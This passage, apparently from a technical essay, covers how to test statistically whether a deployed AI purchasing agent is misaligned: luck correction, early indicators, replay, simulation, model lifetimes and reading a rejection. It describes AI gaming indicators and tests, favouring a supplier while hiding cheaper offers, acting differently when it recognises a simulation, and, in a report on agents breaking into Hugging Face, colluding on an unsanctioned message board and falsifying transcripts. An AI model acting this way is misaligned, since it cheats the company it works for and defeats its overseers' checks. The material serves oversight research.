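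Few purchases come in such neat pairs. If the two orders share only half of the differences between contracts, the company needs 866 pairs.

### Subtracting luck from the result

Poker results are particularly noisy. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

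Their method, the action-informed value assessment tool (AIVAT), subtracts an estimate of luck's contribution from the result of each hand. Suppose a player is equally likely to get a strong or a weak hand, estimated in advance to be worth 10 and −10 chips, so the average before the deal is zero. If the player gets the strong hand and wins 12 chips, the corrected result is 12 − 10 = 2. If the player gets the weak hand and loses 7, it is −7 + 10 = 3. The correction reduces the gap between the two results from 19 chips to 1 and leaves their average at 2.5.

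Poor estimates leave more noise but cause no bias. The odds of each deal are known, so the corrections average zero whatever the estimates are. If the estimates were 4 and −4, for example, the corrected results would be 8 and −3, which still average 2.5. A player also can't look better by changing its style of play to suit the method.

AIVAT applies the same correction to the random choices of any player whose strategy is known. It also averages over the private cards that player could have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way whichever ones they were. Burch and colleagues tested it on a million hands of two-player Texas hold'em between copies of one program. The last column of the table below is calculated from the standard deviations.

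| Method | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 26.0 | 100% |
| Correcting for the cards | 21.3 | 67% |
| Also averaging over private cards | 16.1 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.1 | 10% |

Better value estimates remove more noise. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker where near-perfect estimates are possible, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that AIVAT also removed more noise with DeepStack, a stronger program, than in the experiment above.

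The correction can change the apparent winner. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, reanalyze the 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus played against professionals. Before correction, Pluribus lost an average of 70 thousandths of the larger compulsory bet per hand, with a standard error of 88. After correction with AIVAT, the estimate was a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm didn't have Pluribus's action probabilities, and an existing method that corrects only for the cards reduced the standard error just to 85.

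Their own refinement gives less weight to hands whose value estimates are uncertain, and it reduced the standard error to 75. They report that it needs 43% fewer hands than their unweighted estimate, but that estimate was noisier than the raw results. Compared with the raw results, it needs about 27% fewer hands.

They also show how to abuse the method. By choosing value estimates after seeing the hands, they made all 14 players appear to win by enormous margins, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. With other choices, they could make any player appear to have won or lost. The overseer should therefore fix the value estimates in advance, along with the rest of the test.

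The main obstacle to using AIVAT in purchasing is that it can correct only for luck with known odds. The odds are known for a deck of cards, but nobody knows the probability that a supplier's sales manager is desperate to close a deal this month. The overseer can still correct for any lottery the company runs to allocate contracts, and for the agent's own random choices if the developer records their probabilities. An approximate correction is also possible for market prices. If a contract's final cost depends on steel, the overseer can subtract the effect of the gap between the actual steel price and the forward price at signing, which is roughly the price traders expected.

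### Early indicators in place of final outcomes

None of these methods shortens the 13-week delay. To shorten it, the overseer has to judge contracts by something known earlier, such as the signed price, the first invoice or the number of complaints in the first two weeks.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early indicators into a single prediction of the final outcome. The overseer would take past contracts with known savings and fit a model that predicts the saving from the indicators. The model's prediction for each of the agent's contracts, the surrogate index, then stands in for the saving. The average difference in the index equals the average difference in final outcomes under these conditions:

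- The comparison between the agent's contracts and the others is fair, for example because the company assigned them at random.
- Once the indicators are known, knowing who signed the contract says nothing more about its final saving. This is the surrogacy condition, and it means that the indicators carry the agent's whole effect.
- The indicators predict savings on the new contracts in the same way as on the old ones.

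They tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where nine years of records showed that it had raised employment by 6.4 percentage points on average. A model fitted to three other places estimated 6.1 points from the first six quarters of Riverside data. Averaging the effect over those six quarters would have given 11.7 points, because the effect was large at first and then faded. The method also needed enough early data, since it estimated only 1.1 points from the first quarter alone.

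*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with actual revenue over 18 months and found that the estimated effects were indistinguishable after the first month.

The index would shorten the purchasing overseer's test because it is available sooner and varies less than the savings themselves. If the indicators are available after two weeks and explain half the variance in savings, the index has a variance of 50 instead of 100. A one-point shortfall that passes entirely through the indicators would then take 310 contracts to detect, and the test would end in week 33 instead of week 75. The gain in precision is suspicious, though, because the index varies less, and the result appears more precise, when the indicators predict less. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, warn that the narrow error margins of such indices leave out the uncertainty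 about whether the conditions hold.

The conditions do hold in the dispute example from the previous section, where the two agents differed only in how often they had disputes. Any contract still open after 13 weeks was in dispute. By counting these, the overseer could tell the agents apart with 147 contracts, in week 28 rather than week 101.

### Why misalignment breaks the indicator

An agent with the wrong objective may do well on the indicator because it pursues the indicator itself. Suppose that on past contracts, each extra point of discount in the signed price added 0.8 points to the final saving. A misaligned agent that optimizes only signed prices gets 2 extra points of discount by giving up rebates and the right to return faulty goods. The index rises to 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6%, so the agent looks better than an aligned one, although the actual saving is 5%.

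Athey and colleagues describe the same failure in advertising. Clicks may predict purchases as long as advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people uninterested in the product. Adding another indicator, such as time spent on the website, reduces the bias. An added indicator would help the purchasing overseer only if it measured what the agent was giving away, such as the return terms.

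They also show that if final outcomes can take any value and nothing limits the effect that bypasses the indicators, the data are consistent with a true effect of any size. If that hidden effect is at most c, the index is wrong by at most c, but the overseer doesn't know c for an agent that may be misaligned.

In ordinary business, long-term results seldom reverse early ones. Sigerson and colleagues summarise a workshop with 26 participants from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought such reversals were rare. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months. But Facebook once stopped using some quality signals, such as those against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, and after two years it was less active.

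This record is only limited reassurance for someone overseeing a possibly misaligned agent. The participants also described metric gaming, where a team notices that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60, then sends users a notification every 7 days. An agent that pursues an indicator is more like that team than like a typical product change. Platforms also tend to stop obviously bad changes early, so they have less evidence on how well indicators predict long-term harm than long-term benefit.

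### Checking the indicator on settled contracts

The overseer can test the surrogacy condition once some contracts have settled. Athey and colleagues do this with a regression that predicts the final outcome from both the indicators and the treatment. If the treatment affects the outcome only through the indicators, including it should add nothing to the prediction. In purchasing, this means checking whether the agent's actual savings match the index on average.

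The agent that trades away rebates would fail this check quickly. Its savings are 2.6 points below the index, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so 46 settled contracts would be enough to detect the gap with 80% power, in week 18. Detecting a hidden one-point shortfall in an agent with normal indicators would take 310 settled contracts, or until week 44. A failed check is a reason to distrust the index, but it doesn't prove misalignment, because an aligned agent might also win larger discounts that suppliers partly recover through surcharges.

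The overseer can combine indicators and outcomes by averaging the index over all contracts and adding the average gap between actual savings and the index on the settled ones. This corrects the bias as long as the average gap is the same on pending contracts. But it brings the verdict forward only from week 75 to week 70, because the correction still depends on settled contracts.

Ao and colleagues get much more from the same idea when they choose between customer-service systems. They prove that if an AI judge's bias differs between systems, no number of its scores can guarantee finding the best one. By adding human audits where the judge was least reliable, they picked the best model in all 40 trials of one task and cut the cost of audits by 90%. Their saving comes from buying fewer final outcomes, whereas the purchasing company gets every final outcome for free but has to wait for it.

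### Replaying past cases

Past contracts have already settled, so evaluating the agent on them involves no delay, but someone else negotiated them. Off-policy evaluation uses the records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform. It weights each outcome by the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy took it. If buyers accepted a certain kind of offer 20% of the time and the agent would accept it 40% of the time, the outcomes of those acceptances count double.

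Behnamnia and colleagues study this method for single decisions and note that the weights can have very high variance. A negotiation has many steps, and their weights multiply. Suppose that at each step the buyers chose between two moves with equal probability, while the agent would choose them 70% and 30% of the time. Each weight is then 1.4 or 0.6. The average squared weight is 1.16 for one step and 1.16^H for H steps, so the effective sample size shrinks by roughly that factor.

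| Steps in each negotiation | What 10,000 past negotiations are worth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8,621 |
| 10 | 2,267 |
| 20 | 514 |
| 50 | 6 |

Even a modest difference in behaviour makes the record nearly worthless after 50 steps. Capping the weights reduces the variance but introduces bias. The overseer also needs to know the old policy's probabilities, and can only estimate them if the buyers were human. Finally, replay can't evaluate moves that nobody made. If no buyer ever gave up the right to return faulty goods, the record doesn't show what happens when an agent does.

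### Simulating new cases

A simulator could run 619 negotiations in an afternoon and report each outcome immediately. But we saw earlier how far simulated customers can differ from real ones, and more runs don't reduce that error. Showing with 95% confidence that a simulator's average is within half a point of the real average takes about 1,537 settled contracts, which is more than the test needs. The company could use old contracts for this, but a simulator that is accurate for human buyers may be wrong about an agent with new tactics. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

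Using the simulator to reduce noise is safer. For each real contract, the company has a trusted agent negotiate a simulated version, and uses the simulated saving as a feature in the adjustment model. If real and simulated savings have a correlation of 0.7, R² is 0.49 and the test needs 316 contracts. With a poor simulator, the correlation would be lower and the test would need more contracts. The simulator's errors wouldn't bias the result, provided that the reference contracts go through the same simulator and it is equally accurate for both sets. Similarly, bad predictions slow Hsu and Shekhar's evaluation without making it invalid.

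### Running more copies

Ten copies of the agent would sign 619 contracts in about six weeks, if the company had that many to place, and the last would settle in week 20. If the copies kept working until then, they would sign 1,919 contracts, and misaligned copies would cost the company about $960,000, compared with $375,000 for a single agent over 75 weeks. The company should therefore stop the copies after 619 contracts and wait for them to settle, which would limit the loss to about $310,000.

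This assumes independent contracts. With the quarterly market shocks from our earlier example, ten copies needed 7 quarters of contracts instead of one. Adjusting for a steel price index that explains 75% of the variance of the shocks would cut this to 3 quarters, and would cut a single agent's wait from 11 quarters to 7. The index has to track the shocks that occur, and it won't capture those the copies cause themselves.

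### Comparing the methods

Adjustment, pairing and luck correction reduce the number of contracts needed but don't shorten the delay. After an adjustment with an R² of 0.75, the delay makes up 13 of the remaining 29 weeks, so further noise reduction would save less time. Indicators, replay and simulation can avoid the delay, but the overseer must assume more about an agent whose behaviour is in question.

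| Method | Contracts needed in the example | Delay | What it assumes about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment, R² = 0.75 | 155 instead of 619 | 13 weeks | It can't influence the features |
| Pairing with a trusted buyer | 495 pairs instead of 1,237 | 13 weeks | Its bargaining doesn't affect the buyer's results |
| Luck correction (AIVAT) | A tenth as many in poker, unknown here | 13 weeks | It can't influence the odds of the chance events |
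| Early indicators alone | 310 instead of 619 | 2 weeks | Its whole effect shows in the indicators |
| Indicators corrected by outcomes | Slightly fewer (week 70 instead of 75) | 13 weeks for the correction | Its pending contracts resemble the settled ones |
| Replay of past contracts | No new ones | None | It seldom departs from what buyers did |
| Simulation alone | No real ones | None | It acts as it would in real work, and the simulator responds realistically |
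| Ten copies | 619 or more, signed faster | 13 weeks | Its copies don't share large shocks |

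## Checking whether the test can finish within the agent's useful life

An agent's useful life (L) is the time from its deployment to its replacement, retraining or retirement. The fixed test in our example takes 75 weeks, so a company that replaces its agent after 26 weeks can't complete it. Before starting, the overseer should therefore calculate the smallest shortfall the test could detect in the time available.

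### The smallest shortfall detectable in time

An outcome arrives in time only if the agent finishes the episode at least D weeks before the end of its useful life. At r episodes a week, r(L − D) of them settle in time. Putting this number into the formula for the minimum detectable effect gives a smallest detectable shortfall of

2.49σ/√(r(L − D)).

If L is 26 weeks, 10 × (26 − 13) = 130 contracts settle in time. The smallest shortfall the test can detect with 80% power is 0.22 standard deviations, or 2.2 points. The misaligned agent falls short by one point, so the test would detect it only 31% of the time. To reach 80% power within 26 weeks, the agent would have to sign about 48 contracts a week.

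| Useful life | Contracts settled in time | Smallest detectable shortfall (points) | Power against a one-point shortfall | Contracts a week needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 0 | None | No test possible | No number is enough |
| 17 weeks | 40 | 3.9 | 16% | 155 |
| 26 weeks | 130 | 2.2 | 31% | 48 |
| 39 weeks | 260 | 1.5 | 49% | 24 |
| 52 weeks | 390 | 1.3 | 63% | 16 |
| 72 weeks | 590 | 1.0 | 78% | 11 |
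| 91 weeks | 780 | 0.9 | 87% | 8 |

If D is at least as long as L, no outcome arrives in time, however many contracts or copies the company uses. Reducing the noise helps only if some outcomes arrive in time. An adjustment that explains 75% of the variance would then raise the test's power with the 130 contracts from 31% to 74%.

A verdict in week 26 also comes too late to prevent any of that agent's losses. The overseer could instead test the agent once, earlier, and stop it if it fails. Testing earlier leaves more losses to prevent but provides fewer outcomes to judge by. The best time is week 17, when 40 contracts have settled. On average, a test then would prevent about $7,000 of the $130,000 that a misaligned agent costs over its 26 weeks, compared with $6,500 from dismissing one agent in twenty at random on the first day.

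The retired agent's remaining contracts still settle, and by week 39 the overseer has all 260 outcomes, which give the test 49% power. By then the test is mainly useful for deciding how far to trust the next version.

### How long deployed models last

A company usually builds its agent from a language model that another firm develops and can withdraw. People can use such a model in an application like ChatGPT or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API). Developers often retire a model from the application and the API at different times.

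OpenAI released GPT-5.5, for example, on 23 April 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT and two related products 25 weeks later, on 14 October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements. The model remained available through the API, and OpenAI's list of API shutdowns still had no date for it in mid-November. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, so GPT-5.5 should last at least a year in the API.

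Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that OpenAI directed users to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December, ten weeks after it removed GPT-5.5. A company that switched to Sol the day GPT-5.5 was removed would lose it before the first contract settled. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it will generally retire models "two generations back" to free computing power for newer ones.

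The next table gives lifetimes in weeks, calculated from these sources and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Some end dates are still in the future.

| Model | Weeks in ChatGPT | Weeks in the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | No end date announced |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | No end date announced |

Anthropic's models have had similar lifetimes in its API. By the dates in the company's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 61 weeks. The tentative retirement dates for its newer models are at least a year after release. But customers who use the models through another firm may lose access earlier. The hosting company T-Systems, in its list *Scheduled for Retirement*, gives 30 November 2026 as the end date for Claude Fable 5, 25 weeks after the model's release. Anthropic itself will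 keep the model until at least June 2027.

An overseer with API access could therefore expect between 63% and 87% power to detect the one-point shortfall, but only if the company deployed the agent on the day the model was released. A company that spends eight weeks building and checking its agent loses 80 contracts from the test. If the model stays in an application for 25 weeks, this delay would leave 17 weeks and 40 settled contracts.

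Companies also replace models voluntarily when better ones appear. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since February 2024 the top model has changed 17 times, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A company that switched every time the leader changed would typically replace its purchasing agent six weeks before the first contract settled, though few companies switch that often.

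### Changes under the same name

An agent can change while its model keeps the same name. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on an answer at two settings, because users preferred faster responses. The update also shortened thinking time at a third setting, Extended, by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February, 25 days later. Contracts that an agent negotiated at that setting during those weeks would come from a different policy than those negotiated before and after. In May 2026, OpenAI changed the style and quality of GPT-5.5 Instant's responses in ChatGPT and the API.

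The company can cause similar changes itself. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists the parts of a service that a reliability claim depends on, including the model's weights, its standing instructions, the documents it retrieves, its filters and the routing of requests between models. It recommends that each claim specify the version tested and the changes that would require a new assessment. For a purchasing agent, such changes might include a new model or a rewritten instruction about return terms, but not a corrected spelling mistake.

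A company that edited its agent's instructions once a month would never finish the test if every change restarted it, but if no change did, the test might average over several different agents. As with the rest of the test, the overseer should write down which changes restart it before any outcomes arrive. If the developer offers a dated version of a model, the company should use it, since an undated name may later refer to a different version.

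### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

The new version's record is always short at first, so the overseer may want to add the old version's. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions the past failures of similar software as one kind of evidence that an assessor can use. Engineers also make "proven-in-use" arguments, which rely on a product's service record to justify using it in a new setting. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) notes that the simple probability models behind many of these arguments impose very restrictive requirements. The most basic requirement is that the product is still the same, and an agent with a new model will often fail it.

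A common compromise is to pool the records but give the old one less weight. If the new version has n₁ settled contracts with an average saving of x₁, and the old version has n₀ with an average of x₀, the pooled average is

(n₁x₁ + w·n₀x₀)/(n₁ + w·n₀),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. At w = 0.5, each old contract counts half as much as a new one.

Suppose the company replaces its agent every 26 weeks. When the second version is replaced, it has 130 settled contracts and its predecessor has 260. The table shows how often a pooled test would reject the second version. The threshold in each row gives a 5% false alarm rate if both versions are aligned.

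| Weight on the old record (w) | Both versions misaligned | Only the new one misaligned | Only the old one misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 37% |

Pooling the two versions' records doubles the power if both versions have the same fault. If the fault is new, full pooling halves the power, because the predecessor's good results hide the change. If the new version has corrected an old fault, the test often rejects it because of its predecessor's losses. An overseer who mainly wants to know whether an update made the agent worse should therefore give the old record little or no weight.

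*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) similarly criticises using old data for new engineering systems. In theory, enough data from the new system would correct a misleading old record, but that much data is seldom available. The paper recommends modelling the expected change between the systems instead, which requires expert judgement.

The overseer could do this by assuming that each update changes the average saving by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ (measured in standard deviations of a single contract). The old record is then worth

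1/(1/n₀ + τ²)

contracts from the new version. If τ is 0.1, or one point, the predecessor's 260 contracts are worth 72. Even an unlimited record would be worth only 100, because it can't show what the latest update did. If τ is 0.05, the 260 contracts are worth 158.

Choosing τ is difficult. A company that has used four versions has seen only three updates, and has measured the effect of each one imprecisely. These ordinary updates may also poorly predict the effect of the update the overseer is worried about, one that makes an agent misaligned.

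Pooling contracts from different versions is easier to justify if the company wants to judge the developer. After 75 weeks, a test of all the settled contracts has 80% power to detect an average shortfall of one point. A rejection would be a reason to change developers, although it wouldn't identify the version at fault.

Running two versions side by side gives a fairer comparison, but the overlap may be too short. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. If the customer starts running the replacement on the day of a 60-day notice, none of the replacement's contracts will settle before the old model is retired. OpenAI's six months' notice would allow about 130 contracts to settle, divided between the two agents. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both models and compare their outputs, speed and cost, which takes little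 time but doesn't measure final savings.

### Tests that would take centuries

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the average wait for a single failure is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

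Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts without a strong opinion, software that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, software would therefore need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

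Testing self-driving cars could take more than a decade, even though they seem easier to test because crashes happen more often and many cars can drive at the same time. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse than American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20% safer would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

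These calculations concern rare disasters, while the purchasing agent's shortfall is spread over every contract, so its test takes months instead of centuries. But the same limit applies if the company also worries about rare events. If none of 130 settled contracts includes a double payment, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent double-pays on fewer than 2.3% of its contracts. In all three studies, the product would also change during the test; for example, a car maker that updates its software every few months can't spend 12.5 years testing one version.

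### What to do when there isn't enough time

The company can limit losses from a misaligned agent by giving it smaller contracts. If contracts are worth $10,000 instead of $50,000, a one-point shortfall costs $100 per contract and $26,000 over a 26-week life, instead of $130,000. The test remains just as informative if savings vary as much in percentage terms and there are still ten contracts a week. But people must then negotiate the large contracts, where a good agent would be most valuable. An agent that performs well on small contracts may also behave differently on large ones, so passing the test doesn't justify removing the limit.

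Keeping a version longer gives the overseer more outcomes, but the company forgoes the improvements in later versions. If a new version came out every 26 weeks and each saved another half a point, using the first one for 75 weeks would cost $180,000 in forgone savings. That is nearly half of the $375,000 that a misaligned agent would cost over the same period, and the company loses it even if the agent is aligned. The company may also need the developer's cooperation to keep using an old version. OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers after its formal retirement, and through the API by request, but didn't promise to do the same for other models. A company can keep a model with openly available weights for as long as it likes if it runs the model itself.

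The overseer could also accept more false alarms. With 130 contracts, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% would double the test's power, from 31% to 62%. Reaching 80% power would mean rejecting 38% of aligned agents. That rate might be acceptable if a rejection only leads to a closer inspection or an earlier switch to a version the company already planned to adopt. It would be disruptive if each rejection meant dismantling a system that several departments rely on.

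The remaining choice is to judge each action by what a competent person expects it to lead to, instead of waiting for the outcome. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an early action for a good score many steps later, so an agent may learn a long strategy that exploits the score and that its overseer doesn't understand. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

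In one experiment in the MONA paper, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests that its code could pass without being correct. MONA prevented this because the model earned no extra reward for writing a weak test that made the next step easier.

In purchasing, a specialist could rate each proposed contract on its price, return terms and choice of supplier before the agent signs it. An agent that gave up the right to return faulty goods would get a low rating without a 13-week wait. At $100 per review, this would cost $52,000 a year. The agent would also be unlikely to learn a good strategy that the specialist doesn't recognise as good.

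Foresight is also only as reliable as the person using it, and without outcomes nobody will correct that person's mistakes. MONA reduces an agent's incentive to learn long, hidden strategies, but it doesn't reveal whether an existing agent is aligned. If outcomes arrive only after the agent's useful life ends, the company has to rely on human foresight, keep the stakes low enough to tolerate being wrong, or leave the work to people.

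## Reading the result: what a rejection or a pass shows

Suppose the company keeps its agent long enough to finish the fixed test. By week 75, all 619 contracts have settled, with an average saving of 5.2%. This is below the 5.34% threshold, so the overseer rejects the agent. Savings this low would be unusual for an agent whose true average on these contracts is 6%. But the agent may still be pursuing the company's interest, because an aligned agent can produce the same savings for several reasons.

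### Other explanations for a rejection

The next table lists the main explanations for a rejection other than misalignment, using examples from earlier sections. The third column gives the probability that the test with 619 contracts would reject an aligned agent in each situation.

| Explanation | Example | Chance of rejection | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | True average is 6% | 5% | Test new contracts |
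| Lower skill | True average is 5% | 80% | Look for patterns in the losses |
| Changed market | Rising costs take half a point off every saving | 34% | Compare a trusted buyer's savings in the same weeks |
| Harder tasks | 80% of contracts are for machine parts, instead of 50% | Over 99% | Adjust for the type of goods |
| Faulty reference | Overseer treats the average of 500 past contracts as exact | 14% | Recalculate old savings and enlarge the record |

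A second test on new contracts rules out only bad luck. If the market has changed or the reference is wrong, the second test will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

An unskilled agent that saves 5% costs the company the same $260,000 a year as a misaligned one, so the company may want to replace it either way. The cause of the shortfall matters more for what the company does next. It can give an unskilled agent better instructions or easier contracts, and other departments can keep using the same model for work it does well. If the agent favours a supplier, those other uses become suspect too, and a more capable version might do more damage.

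### Wrong objective or poor execution

Lower skill is the hardest alternative to rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't rule it out. They describe an agent by a reward function, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill and biases. For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, so observing behaviour can't exclude any reward function.

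Suppose the purchasing agent pays one percentage point too much on every contract. It might want to save money but negotiate slightly badly. It might want to enrich suppliers as far as it can without losing its job. It might want the company to lose as much as possible but be so incompetent that it saves 5%. All three explanations fit every contract. More contracts wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the agent's behaviour perfectly.

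When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that choosing the simplest doesn't pick out the right explanation. Reversing both the agent's goal and its planning, so that it wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what it wants, barely lengthens the description. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as one in which the agent wants exactly the actions it takes. The sensible explanation is probably more complex because it has to specify the agent's biases in detail, but they argue for this last step only informally.

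People nevertheless judge each other's motives every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. An overseer can use the normative assumption that honest mistakes seldom favour the same party every time.

Any overpayment benefits some supplier, so the overseer has to look at how the benefits are distributed. Suppose the agent signs equal numbers of contracts with 20 suppliers. A clumsy agent might lose about one point with each, while an agent that favours one supplier might lose 20 points with that supplier and none with the others. The average loss is about one point in both cases. With about 31 contracts per supplier, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a 20-point loss is far too large to put down to luck. But bad luck alone puts the worst of 20 suppliers about 3.4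 points below the average. To keep false alarms at 5% across all 20, the overseer should require a gap of about 5 points.

Even a large gap could have an innocent cause, such as a supplier whose sales tactics work unusually well on this agent. The case for misalignment is stronger if the agent also left cheaper offers out of its reports, since a clumsy agent has no obvious reason to do that. This is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, so replying to them does not require rejecting their theorem.

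### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A wrong objective might also produce more consistent errors than a lack of skill. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The paper calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

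The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI risk. On tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of the error. Because harder tasks also take longer, the researchers compared attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

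The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging up to 32 answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of capable AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

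If Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper is right, a rejected agent is more likely to be erratic than misaligned. But a LessWrong critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a model can make the same mistake every time because it lacks the ability to do better, which isn't evidence of a wrong goal. It also points out that the measure is a ratio, so a model with almost no error of either kind could still score close to 1. A reply from the paper's side agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure.

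A wrong objective can also produce inconsistent errors. Suppose the purchasing agent should always refuse a certain bad offer but accepts it with probability p. If we score a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the variance is a fraction 1 − p of the total error. If the agent deliberately accepted the offer one time in ten to favour a supplier, variance would make up 90% of its error, and its errors would look mostly random.

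Repeating a simulated negotiation 30 times can still help the overseer find the cause of a loss, though the results don't show the agent's goals. If the agent gives up the right to return faulty goods every time, its instructions may be flawed. If it does so only three times, the company could have it draft several versions of each contract and discard any that differ from the rest.

### What the agents' own records can add

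Logs of an agent's actions and reasoning sometimes reveal motives that outcomes don't. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged without permission.

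Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. During the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the automatic scorer, so a failing score could have come from an honest agent that had failed an impossible task. The transcripts, unlike the scores, showed that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they worked together on ways to cheat. They also showed that about 700 of these agents joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others.

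About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although METR found only small, obvious tests of falsification. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes and ran on one of the models involved in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the agents' analysis but couldn't rule it out.

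Written reasoning is behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it too. To infer motives from it, the investigator has to assume that the agent doesn't write it for show. That was plausible here, because the agents tried hard to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning.

A rejection gives the purchasing overseer good reason to read the agent's contracts. A specialist could review the 30 with the largest losses, mixed with 30 ordinary ones. The savings would be left out, so that the specialist could judge the agent's decisions without knowing which ones turned out badly.

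### How likely a rejected agent is to be misaligned

The overseer can't work out from the false alarm rate alone how likely a rejected agent is to be misaligned, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all agents that are misaligned.

Suppose 1% of agents are misaligned, and a test has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. Among 1,000 agents, the test will on average reject 8 of the 10 misaligned ones and 49.5 of the 990 aligned ones. A rejected agent is therefore misaligned with probability 8/57.5, or about 14%.

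| Misaligned before the test | After a rejection | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

This calculation assumes that every aligned agent averages 6%. If 50 of the 990 aligned agents are clumsy and average only 5%, the test rejects 40 of them as well, and the probability that a rejected agent is misaligned falls from 14% to 8%.

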